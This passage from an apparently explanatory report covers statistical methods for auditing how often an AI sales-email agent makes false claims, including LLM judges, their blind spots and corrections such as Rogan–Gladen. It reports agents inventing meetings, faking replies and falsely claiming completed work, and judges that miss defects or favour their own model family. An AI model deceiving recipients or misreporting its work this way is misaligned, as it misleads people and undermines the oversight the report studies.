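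Relying too heavily on the score widens the range. Squaring the score (setting γ to 2) narrowed the range by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made violations 20% of the sample, but the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated risk score much worse at picking out violations, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, though the range became 63% wider. An outreach auditor can therefore use a fairly crude score, based on the age of the record behind a claim, a mention of contact that isn't in the logs, or complaints from recipients, as long as the auditor knows each email's chance of selection and keeps it above zero.

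Pinterest's results may not carry over fully to email. The labelling model can judge an image mostly by looking at it, whereas the auditor may need a week of phone calls to find out whether Sam met Dana. With 2,000 labels instead of 50,000, a single low-risk email with a large weight can change the estimate a lot, so the auditor should favour risky emails less strongly. Outsiders can test the method on simulated data, but they can't check Pinterest's violation rates because the company keeps them confidential.

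### When the sample contains nothing false

If the auditor draws 300 independent emails and finds nothing false, the true rate of false emails could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 honest emails in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Higher rates make such a run even less likely, so statisticians treat 1% as the upper limit with 95% confidence. In general, when an auditor finds no false emails, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of draws, an approximation called the rule of three.

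For Rotamere, 1% would mean 20,000 emails. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need to draw 3,000 emails and find no false claims. Meta similarly publishes only an upper limit for violations that are too rare to estimate precisely.

The rule works only if the draws are independent. If the 300 emails came from ten campaigns, 30 from each, and ρ were 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 31 independent emails, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

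Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. An auditor should expect the same question, because an auditor who checked only product claims could find nothing wrong in 300 emails even if many of them mentioned meetings that never happened.

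### Follow-up emails

Rotamere writes to 500,000 people four times each. To estimate what share of them received a false claim, the auditor should sample recipients instead of emails and read all four emails sent to each one. Some claims can only be checked against the other emails the same person received. "This is my last email" is false if another one follows, and whether "as I mentioned last week" is true depends on what the agent wrote last week.

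Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar measure for Pinterest, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. They propose sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but leave the details to future work. Four emails are few enough to read in full, and an auditor who read only two might miss the false one.

If the auditor reads four emails to each of 500 people, the estimated rate per message will be less precise than with 2,000 separately drawn emails, because a mistake in one person's record may appear in all four emails to that person. The auditor can use the design effect formula here too, with recipients in place of campaigns.

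Many sequences will be shorter than planned, since the agent stops writing to people who ask it to. Someone who received four emails is four times as likely to appear in a random draw of emails as someone who unsubscribed after one. If the auditor draws emails and looks up the full sequence behind each, the person with four emails should therefore count a quarter as much as the person with one in the rate per recipient. For sequences that run from one month into the next, the simplest rule is to assign each to the month in which it began and wait for it to finish.

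### Changes during the month

Companies can change an agent's prompt, data seller or underlying model at any time. Suppose Rotamere switches models on the 20th. Over the month, it sends 1,300,000 emails with the old model and 700,000 with the new one, and the share containing a false model-written claim is 4% for the old model and 10% for the new one. The rate for all emails sent that month is 0.65 × 4% + 0.35 × 10%, or 6.1%, which is too high for the old model and too low for the new one. An auditor who sampled only the first week would report 4% and miss the change.

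The log should therefore record which template, prompt and model produced each email, so that the auditor can treat each version as a separate stratum. With 500 emails from each of Rotamere's two models, the difference of 6 points would have a margin of error of about 3, so the auditor could conclude that the new model is worse. Pinterest keeps similar records for every daily run. When it replaces the model behind its risk scores, it samples with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

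The auditor should spread the sample across the whole month even if nobody changes the agent's settings, because the agent may become less accurate over time, as most of the AI Village's models did.

### Why flagged messages give no rate

Rotamere may already have a folder of suspicious emails that a filter or an angry recipient flagged. These emails alone can't provide a deception rate, even though they are easy to get and many of them will contain something false.

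Suppose the folder contains 400 emails and the auditor finds false claims in 240 of them. That 60% rate applies only to the folder. Dividing 240 by all two million emails gives 0.012%, which is a minimum, since nobody has checked the other 1,999,600. If just 1% of those contain a false claim, there are about 20,000 more. If the folder holds more emails the next month, that wouldn't prove the agent had got worse, because someone might have made the filter stricter.

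Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients choose to report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to violating content. They note that many people don't report harmful content and some seek it out.

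The auditor can still use the folder as a high-risk stratum if they also take a random sample of the unflagged emails. If 12 of 1,000 sampled unflagged emails contain a false claim, the estimate for all unflagged emails in the campaign is about 24,000. Adding the 240 from the folder gives an overall rate of about 1.2%, and only about one in a hundred of the false emails are in the folder. The folder is more useful for identifying the kinds of false claim the agent makes, such as invented meetings, which the auditor can then search for in the rest of the log.

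## How well can a language model check the claims in a message?

One person would need about 330 hours to check a sample of 2,000 Rotamere emails at ten minutes each. A language model judge could label them far faster, and could also label the other 1,998,000. In tests, judges that receive the relevant facts have agreed closely with people. But when most claims are honest, a judge can agree with people almost all the time and still miss most of the deceptive ones.

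### From email to label

Researchers who use language models to fact-check long texts usually have the model split the text into claims, then check each claim against evidence. Here is how that would work for Rotamere's sentence about the front desk:

| Step | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the email into claims | "Your front desk still takes every booking by phone", without the opinion about hard work | The model leaves out claims that the email only implies |
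| Make each claim self-contained | "On the day of the email, the front desk at Harbour Dental, where Dana works, took every booking by phone" | The model changes the meaning |
| Retrieve records | A data seller's entry on Harbour Dental | The search returns another company's page |
| Compare | The entry matches the claim but is 14 months old | The model treats missing evidence as proof of falsehood |
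| Return a label and a quotation | "Unsupported", with the entry's wording and date | The quotation is real but doesn't justify the label |

Small error rates add up over five steps. If each step handles 95% of claims correctly and the errors are independent, only about 77% of claims complete all five steps without an error.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that covers the first two steps. It goes through a text sentence by sentence, removes anything that can't be verified, uses context to resolve ambiguous words, and writes out the remaining claims. If readers probably wouldn't agree on what a sentence means, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. This prevents some wrong verdicts, but in an audit it would leave vague sentences unchecked. The auditor should keep the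 discarded sentences and have someone read a sample.

Implied claims are harder to catch than stated ones, because a model looking for stated facts may miss what Sam's signature or a fake "Re:" implies. A person can write out the template's implied claims once. For the model-written text, the auditor can give the judge a list of tactics to check for, such as fake replies and invented familiarity, with examples of what each implies.

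The model can also change a claim while rewriting it. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the new version may be true even though it misrepresents the original, which makes the text look more accurate than it is. For example, the model might turn "Rotamere cuts missed appointments by 30%" into "One clinic using Rotamere cut missed appointments by 30%". The trial report supports the new sentence, but that sentence wasn't in the message Dana read. Asking the model in a second prompt whether each claim follows from the original text can catch some of these changes. When Metropolitansky and Larson tried this on 80 claims they had labelled by hand, the model's answers differed from their labels on five.

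Leaving context out of an extracted claim can reverse the verdict on it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the extracted claim says only that he "supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation of something else, and the judge will call the claim false. In another of their examples, a presidential adviser described as the "architect" of immigration policies becomes "an architect" in the extracted claim. The search finds a man with the same surname who designs buildings, so the judge calls the claim true based on evidence about the wrong person.

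They suggest checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with its full context restored, to see whether the verdict changes. An auditor could do the same and send claims with conflicting verdicts to a human reviewer.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context by attaching each part of it separately to a core fact. The sentence about Leeds would become "Sam talked with Dana", with "Leeds" and "March" attached. If Sam's calendar showed that they talked in Leeds in April, the judge could mark only the month as wrong, and the auditor could probably dismiss the error as immaterial.

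Liu and colleagues tested claim checking by a language model on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using Wikipedia articles as evidence. The accuracy scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores from human labels and differed from them by an average of about 8 percentage points per biography. Two earlier methods did almost as well, so the good results don't depend on one design.

But everyone in that test had a Wikipedia article, whereas a small dental clinic may have only an old database entry and a website. The score also treats contradicted and unsupported facts alike, but an auditor needs to separate them to calculate a range for the share of false claims.

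### When the records don't settle the claim

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task much like the comparison step. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which they disagreed. The models disagreed with the majority of people on 28% to 36% of 1,000 pairs.

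All nine models misjudged the same 51 pairs. In about half of their errors on these pairs, the models called a pair a contradiction when it wasn't one, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions. This is indirect evidence that judges mistake missing evidence for falsehood, because some of these errors could instead be rejections of statements that the evidence supports.

Such mistakes would make an audit look more certain than it is. In the earlier sample of 1,000 model-written claims, 40 were contradicted and 260 unsupported. If the judge labelled a tenth of the unsupported claims as contradicted, the minimum share of false claims would appear to rise from 4% to 6.6%.

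One safeguard is to accept "contradicted" only when the judge quotes a record that conflicts with the claim, much as KnownLieBench required its judge to quote each lie. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the record and send the claim to a person if they don't. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones from the website of another business named Harbour Dental, so the judge should also return the address or company number on the record.

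### The ordering agent whose judge missed most defects

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) of the company Lumivate compared a judge's output with a thorough human review. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The conversations came from a test program rather than real customers, and each contained five to nine customer messages.

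The judge scored each conversation on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised its replies. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate check, which Zhang and colleagues call the gate, determined whether the conversation passed or failed.

In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. With so few problems, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. The problems across the batches included orders placed without clear confirmation and items that appeared in the customer's basket without being requested.

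But the judge had often written about such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with confirming the order or with the contents of the basket. None of the three criteria covered these problems, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Neither the scores nor the notes affected whether a conversation passed, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule.

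So the low catch rates measure the system around the model at least as much as the model's own ability to find errors. That ability is unclear because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the notes were false alarms. The samples are small and come from a single client, and the test program favoured complicated orders, which the system handled worst. The 0 out of 23 result depends on one analyst's reading. The exact rates probably won't apply to other agents, but other companies could easily make the same design mistakes.

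A sales team might have a language model score draft emails for relevance, tone and personalisation. The model could give "It was good to talk in Leeds in March" full marks for personalisation even if the conversation never happened. To catch the false claim, the team would need separate categories for claims about past contact, the product, the recipient, the sender and the outside world, plus one for anything else that looks wrong. Whoever counts the results would also need to see every flag.

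Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did better on defects visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic, than on those that required comparing the reply with earlier messages. A judge that reads one outreach email at a time has the same limitation, so it needs the message log to catch claims that conflict across emails.

### What 97% agreement can hide

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *DECEPEVAL*. They tested nine models on 1,532 workplace tasks, each with a routine version and a version that included some inducement to deceive. In one task, an agent tries to download a maintenance document, receives an error message and must report what happened. Claiming to have the document after seeing the error counts as deception.

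The judge, Claude Fable 5, receives the true facts of the task, the information the agent saw, a record of its actions and its final report. To test the judge, Xu and colleagues picked 100 cases at random and had five volunteers assess each one. The judge agreed with the volunteers' combined verdict in 97% of cases. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 92% and 99%.

This result is hard to apply to cold emails for two reasons. The judge had the ground truth, which for Rotamere would mean knowing how Dana's front desk takes bookings. Deception was also common, with the judge labeling nearly 40% of runs across the whole benchmark as deceptive. If about 40 of the 100 cases were deceptive, the judge found at least 37 of them, even if all three disagreements were misses. The disagreements mostly arose because the judge flagged subtle concealment that the volunteers did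 not.

The same 97% would mean much less if deception were rare. Sensitivity is the share of truly deceptive items that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest items that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims in Rotamere's emails are deceptive. Three very different judges could all agree with the correct labels 97% of the time:

| Deceptive claims flagged (of 30) | Honest claims wrongly flagged (of 970) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
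|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 97% | 50% | 98.5% |
| 27 | 27 | 97% | 90% | 97.2% |

A judge that never flags anything gets the same agreement score as one that finds nine-tenths of the deceptive claims, because most of the score comes from the 970 honest claims. An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately. The human check of El and Zou's judge covered only 20 sales pitches, so it also leaves that judge's sensitivity in doubt.

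### Should a model check a model?

Some people who build outreach agents reject language model judges altogether. Klein, a business consultant who runs his own sales agent, argues in *How do you prevent hallucinations and off-brand messages?* that a judge has the same weaknesses as the agent it checks, so text that misleads one can mislead the other. He instead uses fixed rules for anything with a known answer, such as a price or what a customer said in an earlier email. He offers no data, but several experiments support part of his argument.

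Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on about 48 items in 1,000, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent.

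Using a model from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as closely correlated between models from different companies as between Google's own models. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit with 21 judges checking labels on products in online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, their answer matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

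Judges can also favour text from their own family of models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. When judging code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a test of following simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges favoured themselves only slightly, and the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

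A judge can be biased toward its own model family even when it never sees its own writing. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four older families of models. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges supported the same answers. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found their own family's wording more predictable. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones, so an auditor can't assume every judge has it.

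In most of these experiments, judges chose between answers or gave scores, and none tested whether a claim in an email matched a company's records. They also don't show what happens when the judge has evidence that the agent lacked. If the agent invented the talk in Leeds, a judge with Sam's calendar could discover this even if the judge and the agent ran on the same model. The judge might still misread the calendar, perhaps by taking an entry for another Dana as proof of the meeting. It therefore matters more to give the judge separate evidence than to run it on a separate model, though the auditor should do both.

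Like a human auditor, the judge must not use the agent's own notes as evidence. The auditor should also tell the judge to rely on the records rather than its own knowledge, since the judge and the agent may have learned the same outdated rule about online booking.

Fixed rules are still better where they work. A program can compare a quoted price with the price list, or look for any earlier contact with Dana in the logs, and clever wording won't change the result. But a program can't easily recognise that "great catching up by the station" claims a meeting. A judge can identify that claim and pass it to a program that searches the logs. Klein's own system has a model flag problems that his rules miss and leaves the decision to a person, so he doesn't exclude models from checking entirely.

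An audit can also tolerate more errors than a filter that decides which emails to send. If a filter misses an invented meeting, Dana receives the email. But an auditor who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong.

### What human reviewers must still do

To measure those mistakes, reviewers have to label a random sample of claims themselves, including claims the judge passed. If they check only the flagged claims, they find the false alarms but none of the misses. A judge that flags nothing, like the gate in the ordering agent's batch of 100 conversations, gives no information about the true rate. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate judges are and which errors they share.

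At least two reviewers should label the conversations, without seeing the judge's labels first. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 conversations without the judge's scores. They agreed on whether there was a defect in 90% of the conversations, but one flagged 15 and the other only 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements turned out to be real defects that one reader had missed. If the eight shared flags were also correct, at least 15 conversations were defective, and the second reader found at most nine of them. Reviewers should therefore compare their labels after working separately, and recheck the records wherever they differ.

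People must also decide what counts as misleading, write the judge's categories and investigate claims that can't be checked against the records. When Rotamere changes its agent or the auditor changes the judge, the reviewers need to label a new sample, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

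## How is a judge's raw count turned into an estimate with an error range?

Suppose Rotamere has corrected its template, and a judge labels 20,000 randomly chosen emails from the following month as deceptive or honest. It flags 1,200 of them, or 6.0%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some of the emails that it passed are deceptive. To measure both kinds of mistake, human reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 without seeing the judge's labels:

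| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flag | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Reviewers pass | 28 | 932 | 960 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

If we assume for now that the reviewers are always right, the judge correctly flagged 34 of the 40 deceptive emails, a sensitivity of 0.85, and correctly passed 932 of the 960 honest ones, a specificity of about 0.971.

The auditor can correct the 6.0% by working backwards from the judge's error rates or by adding the average difference between the reviewers' labels and the judge's. Both methods give a deception rate of about 3.8%, but their margins of error differ.

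### Working backwards from the flags

The judge can flag an email for two reasons. Either the email is deceptive and the judge catches it, or the email is honest and the judge raises a false alarm. So

share flagged = deception rate × sensitivity + (1 − deception rate) × (1 − specificity)

The auditor has an estimate of everything here except the deception rate. Rearranging gives

deception rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

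This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For Rotamere, it gives (0.060 + 0.971 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.971 − 1), or about 3.8%.

The auditor can check the estimate by using it to recalculate the number of flags. If 3.8% of the 20,000 emails are deceptive, or about 750, the judge catches about 640 of them. It also flags about 560 of the 19,250 honest emails, which brings the total to 1,200. Almost half of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 3% of honest emails.

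The estimate is uncertain because all three numbers in the formula come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share flagged, θ (theta) is the corrected rate, *S* is sensitivity and *C* is specificity. The judge labelled *n* emails, and the reviewers found *m*₀ honest ones and *m*₁ deceptive ones. When *n* is 20,000, *m*₀ is 960 and *m*₁ is 40, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also adjust the range slightly for small samples.

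The auditor would have done better to ignore the judge. The reviewers' count alone, 40 in 1,000, gives a rate of 4.0% with a smaller margin of 1.2 points.

### Adding the average difference

Among the 1,000 emails that both labelled, the reviewers flagged 40 and the judge flagged 62, so the judge overcounts by 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's raw rate of 6.0% gives an estimate of 3.8%.

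This method is called prediction-powered inference, and it doesn't require the auditor to calculate sensitivity or specificity. In general,

deception rate = judge's rate in all the emails + average of (reviewers' label − judge's label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.

The margin is about 1.2 points, almost the same as for the reviewers' labels alone, because the judge and the reviewers disagree on 34 of the 1,000 emails, nearly as many as the 40 that the reviewers flagged. An estimate that uses the difference depends on how many disagreements happen to land in the sample, and that number varies by chance almost as much as the number of deceptive emails, which determines the estimate from the reviewers' labels alone.

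A small change makes the judge much more useful. The same sum can be written as

deception rate = reviewers' rate + *w* × (judge's rate in all the emails − judge's rate in the sample)

With *w* equal to 1, this is 4.0% + (6.0% − 6.2%), or 3.8% again. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of emails in the sample than elsewhere. This suggests that the sample contains slightly too many deceptive emails, so the formula lowers the reviewers' rate.

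But a weight of 1 counts every extra flag as one more deceptive email. In the sample, only 34 of the 62 flagged emails (55%) were deceptive, compared with 6 of the 938 that the judge passed (0.6%). A flagged email is therefore about 54 percentage points more likely to be deceptive than one that passed, so the best weight is about 0.54. The estimate becomes 4.0% − 0.54 × 0.2%, or 3.9%, with a margin of about 0.9 points. Statisticians call the weighted version PPI++.

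| Method | Estimate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | 6.0% | 0.3 |
| Reviewers' labels alone | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.8% | 1.4 |
| Plain difference | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Weighted difference | 3.9% | 0.9 |

The raw count is the furthest from the true rate, yet it has the smallest margin of error because that margin covers only random sampling variation and ignores the judge's mistakes.

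To get a margin of 0.9 points without the judge, the reviewers would have to read about 730 more emails, which would take roughly 120 hours at ten minutes each. Having the judge label all 2,000,000 emails instead of 20,000 would hardly narrow the margin, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 that people read.

### Why false alarms matter most when deception is rare

If 3.8% of emails are deceptive, there are about 25 honest emails for every deceptive one. The judge then has about 25 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to miss a deception, so a small error in measuring its specificity changes the result far more than the same error in measuring its sensitivity. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method and warn that getting the false-alarm rate right is especially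 important when failures are rare.

The next table keeps the share flagged at 6.0% and the sensitivity at 0.85, and changes only the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected deception rate |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 2.5% |
| 0.971 | 3.8% |
| 0.98 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 6.0% |

An auditor who used the judge developer's specificity of 0.95, instead of measuring it on Rotamere's emails, would report a third of the true rate. A similar mistake about sensitivity would do less harm, since raising sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers the corrected rate only from 4.3% to 3.3%.

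Medical researchers face the same problem. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) re-examine a survey of Covid antibodies among blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020. Of 4,799 samples, 77 tested positive, or 1.6%. The test had also given a positive result on 3 of 800 samples taken before the pandemic, so about 18 of the 77 positives were probably false. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects for these false positives and for the test's 95% sensitivity, gives a rate of 1.3%. If 6 of the 800 earlier samples had tested positive instead of 3, the corrected rate would have been 0.9%, almost a third lower.

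Kuh and colleagues used a single statistical model to estimate the antibody rate and the test's error rates together, while adjusting for differences between the donors and the city's population. The estimated antibody rate kept falling as they added factors such as postcode and age. Simulations suggested that weak starting assumptions in the model had affected its estimate of specificity, which in turn lowered the estimated antibody rate. An auditor who adjusts for industry, region and prompt version all at once could have the same problem, so it is worth checking the result against the simple formula.

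If the judge flags fewer emails than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative deception rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers, reports zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. That threshold is the judge's measured false-alarm rate, based on three false alarms in 94 pairs (a specificity of 0.968). With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a reported zero doesn't show that there were no similar pairs.

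A judge that flags nothing is a worse case. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no correction could have recovered the 23 defects that the ordering agent's gate missed. The difference method would still work, but only by relying entirely on the reviewers' count.

### Which emails the reviewers should read

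Both methods assume that the judge makes mistakes as often in the reviewers' sample as in the rest of the emails. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw the sample at random from the emails that the judge labelled.

Estimates can be badly wrong if the auditor selects emails by the judge's verdict but treats them as an ordinary random sample. Suppose that, for efficiency, the reviewers read 500 emails that the judge flagged and 500 that it passed. They would find about 274 deceptive emails among the flagged ones and 3 among the others. If the auditor treated these 1,000 emails as a random sample, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.99 and its specificity 0.69. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then give a deception rate of −37%, and the plain difference method would give −16%.

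Those answers are at least obviously wrong. Subtler departures from random sampling, such as reviewers skipping the emails whose records take longest to find, give answers that look reasonable.

The 500-and-500 design works if the auditor weights each group's result by its share of all emails, as in any stratified sample. Flagged emails make up 6% of the total, and 54.8% of them are deceptive. Among the other 94%, the rate is 0.6%. The overall estimate is therefore 0.06 × 54.8% + 0.94 × 0.6%, or about 3.9%, with a margin of about 0.7 points. This margin is smaller than the 0.9 points from a plain random sample because reviewers spend more of their time on emails that could be either deceptive or honest.

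The reviewers' sample also needs the same structure as the audit. If the 20,000 emails come from hundreds of campaigns and the reviewers' 1,000 come from ten, the auditor learns little about how the judge performs on the other campaigns. Sensitivity measured on single claims can't correct a rate per email, because an email with three false claims gives the judge three chances to flag it.

Grouped emails also make the margins above too small. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of the results are the error range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times, redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. It also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. An auditor could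 similarly redraw whole campaigns, or all the emails to a recipient, instead of single emails.

### Which correction to use

Recent papers agree that an auditor shouldn't report a judge's raw count as the true rate, but they differ on which correction is best, partly because they make different assumptions about where the human labels come from.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the weighted difference has a smaller margin than the plain difference, which has a smaller margin than Rogan–Gladen, when samples are large and people label a random part of the same data. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With only 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the weighted method's error ranges were 27 to 30 points wide on average, while Rogan–Gladen's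 were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless.

Those judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing and 2 is perfect. Rotamere's judge scores 1.82, so its Rogan–Gladen margin is only about one and a half times as wide as the weighted one. Chen and colleagues also simulated no true rates below 10%, so their simulations don't directly test rates as low as Rotamere's.

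Lee and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2025, recommend Rogan–Gladen because human labels often come from older data. Suppose Rotamere's deception rate rises to 10% the next month, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will then flag about 11.1% of emails. If the auditor reuses the old 1,000 labels, the three methods give very different results:

| Method | Estimate when the true rate is 10% |
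|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |
| Plain difference | 8.9% |
| Weighted difference | 6.7% |

The weighted method does worst because it starts from the reviewers' old rate of 4.0% and gives the judge's new flags only about half weight. This weighting makes the estimate precise when the reviewers' sample is fresh, but slow to reflect a change when the sample is old.

Rogan–Gladen gets the right answer here only because the judge's error rates didn't change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where they differed between two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did somewhat better with Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind,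 and even the end of the error range most favorable to Gemma had it behind Qwen.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the range then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The weighted difference correctly put Gemma in front but overstated the lead at about 15 points, and its range of 6 to 24 points didn't include the true figure. When a judge is this bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

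Something similar could happen if Rotamere switched to a model that writes more believable falsehoods. Suppose the new model deceives in 8% of emails, but the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 85%. The judge would flag about 5.9% of all emails, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 3.6%. The new model would appear slightly more honest than the old one, even though it deceives twice as often.

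Some researchers doubt that the judge is worth using. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings. Compared with having people check a random sample of answers, using the judge and correcting it with human labels would have saved labels in only 6 pairings, and in none on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as doing without it.

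These figures are a best case for the judge, because they assume its labels are free and unlimited and the auditor can choose the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for people to label. By the same measure, Rotamere's judge would need about a quarter more human labels than a direct check. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested beat human labels alone, although one did on an easier test.

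However, both comparisons use the Rogan–Gladen correction. The weighted difference can give a poor judge a weight close to zero, so with a reasonably large sample it should rarely do much worse than human labels alone. With very few labels, the weight is uncertain and this advantage may disappear.

When human labels are scarce, Shen and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This can bias the result slightly but reduces random variation. On two sets of real data, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best standard methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unsure labels separately reduced it by up to about 30%. For an auditor with 1,000 labels, the smaller gain is probably not worth the added complexity.

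An auditor may want to know only whether the rate is below some limit, such as 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this that accounts for the judge's error rates and limits the chance of wrongly approving a system. Rotamere probably could not show that its rate is below 5%, because the range around the weighted estimate (3.9% ± 0.9 points) stays only just under the limit and the Rogan–Gladen range goes over it.

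For most outreach audits, the weighted difference with a fresh random sample of human labels seems the best choice. Rogan–Gladen is useful as a check, or when the auditor must rely on older labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed. For any method, Fiedler recommends reporting the number of human labels and where they came from, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the uncertainty in each.

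### When the reviewers lack the facts

We have assumed so far that the reviewers' labels are correct. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation. The assumption is a bigger problem for outreach emails than for multiple-choice questions, because the reviewers may have no way to find out how Dana's front desk takes bookings.

Suppose the reviewers passed 100 of the 960 emails only because no record could settle one of the claims. If all 100 are honest, the sample contains 40 deceptive emails. If all 100 are deceptive, it contains 140. The plain difference method needs only the reviewers' total, so the auditor can run it twice:

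- 6.0% + (4.0% − 6.2%) = 3.8%
- 6.0% + (14.0% − 6.2%) = 13.8%

The 0.9-point margin doesn't account for this 10-point gap. Reading more emails with the same records would reduce the margin but not the gap.

Following up the 100 emails narrows the range, as it does for unsupported claims. If 15 turn out to be deceptive, 65 turn out to be honest and 20 remain unsettled, the sample contains between 55 and 75 deceptive emails. The corrected rate is then between 5.3% and 7.3%, before allowing for chance.

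New facts can also change the judge's score. If the judge had flagged 12 of those 15 emails, then 12 of its 28 "false alarms" were correct, and its specificity rises from 0.971 to 0.983. An auditor who had adjusted the judge to agree with the reviewers would have made it miss real deception.

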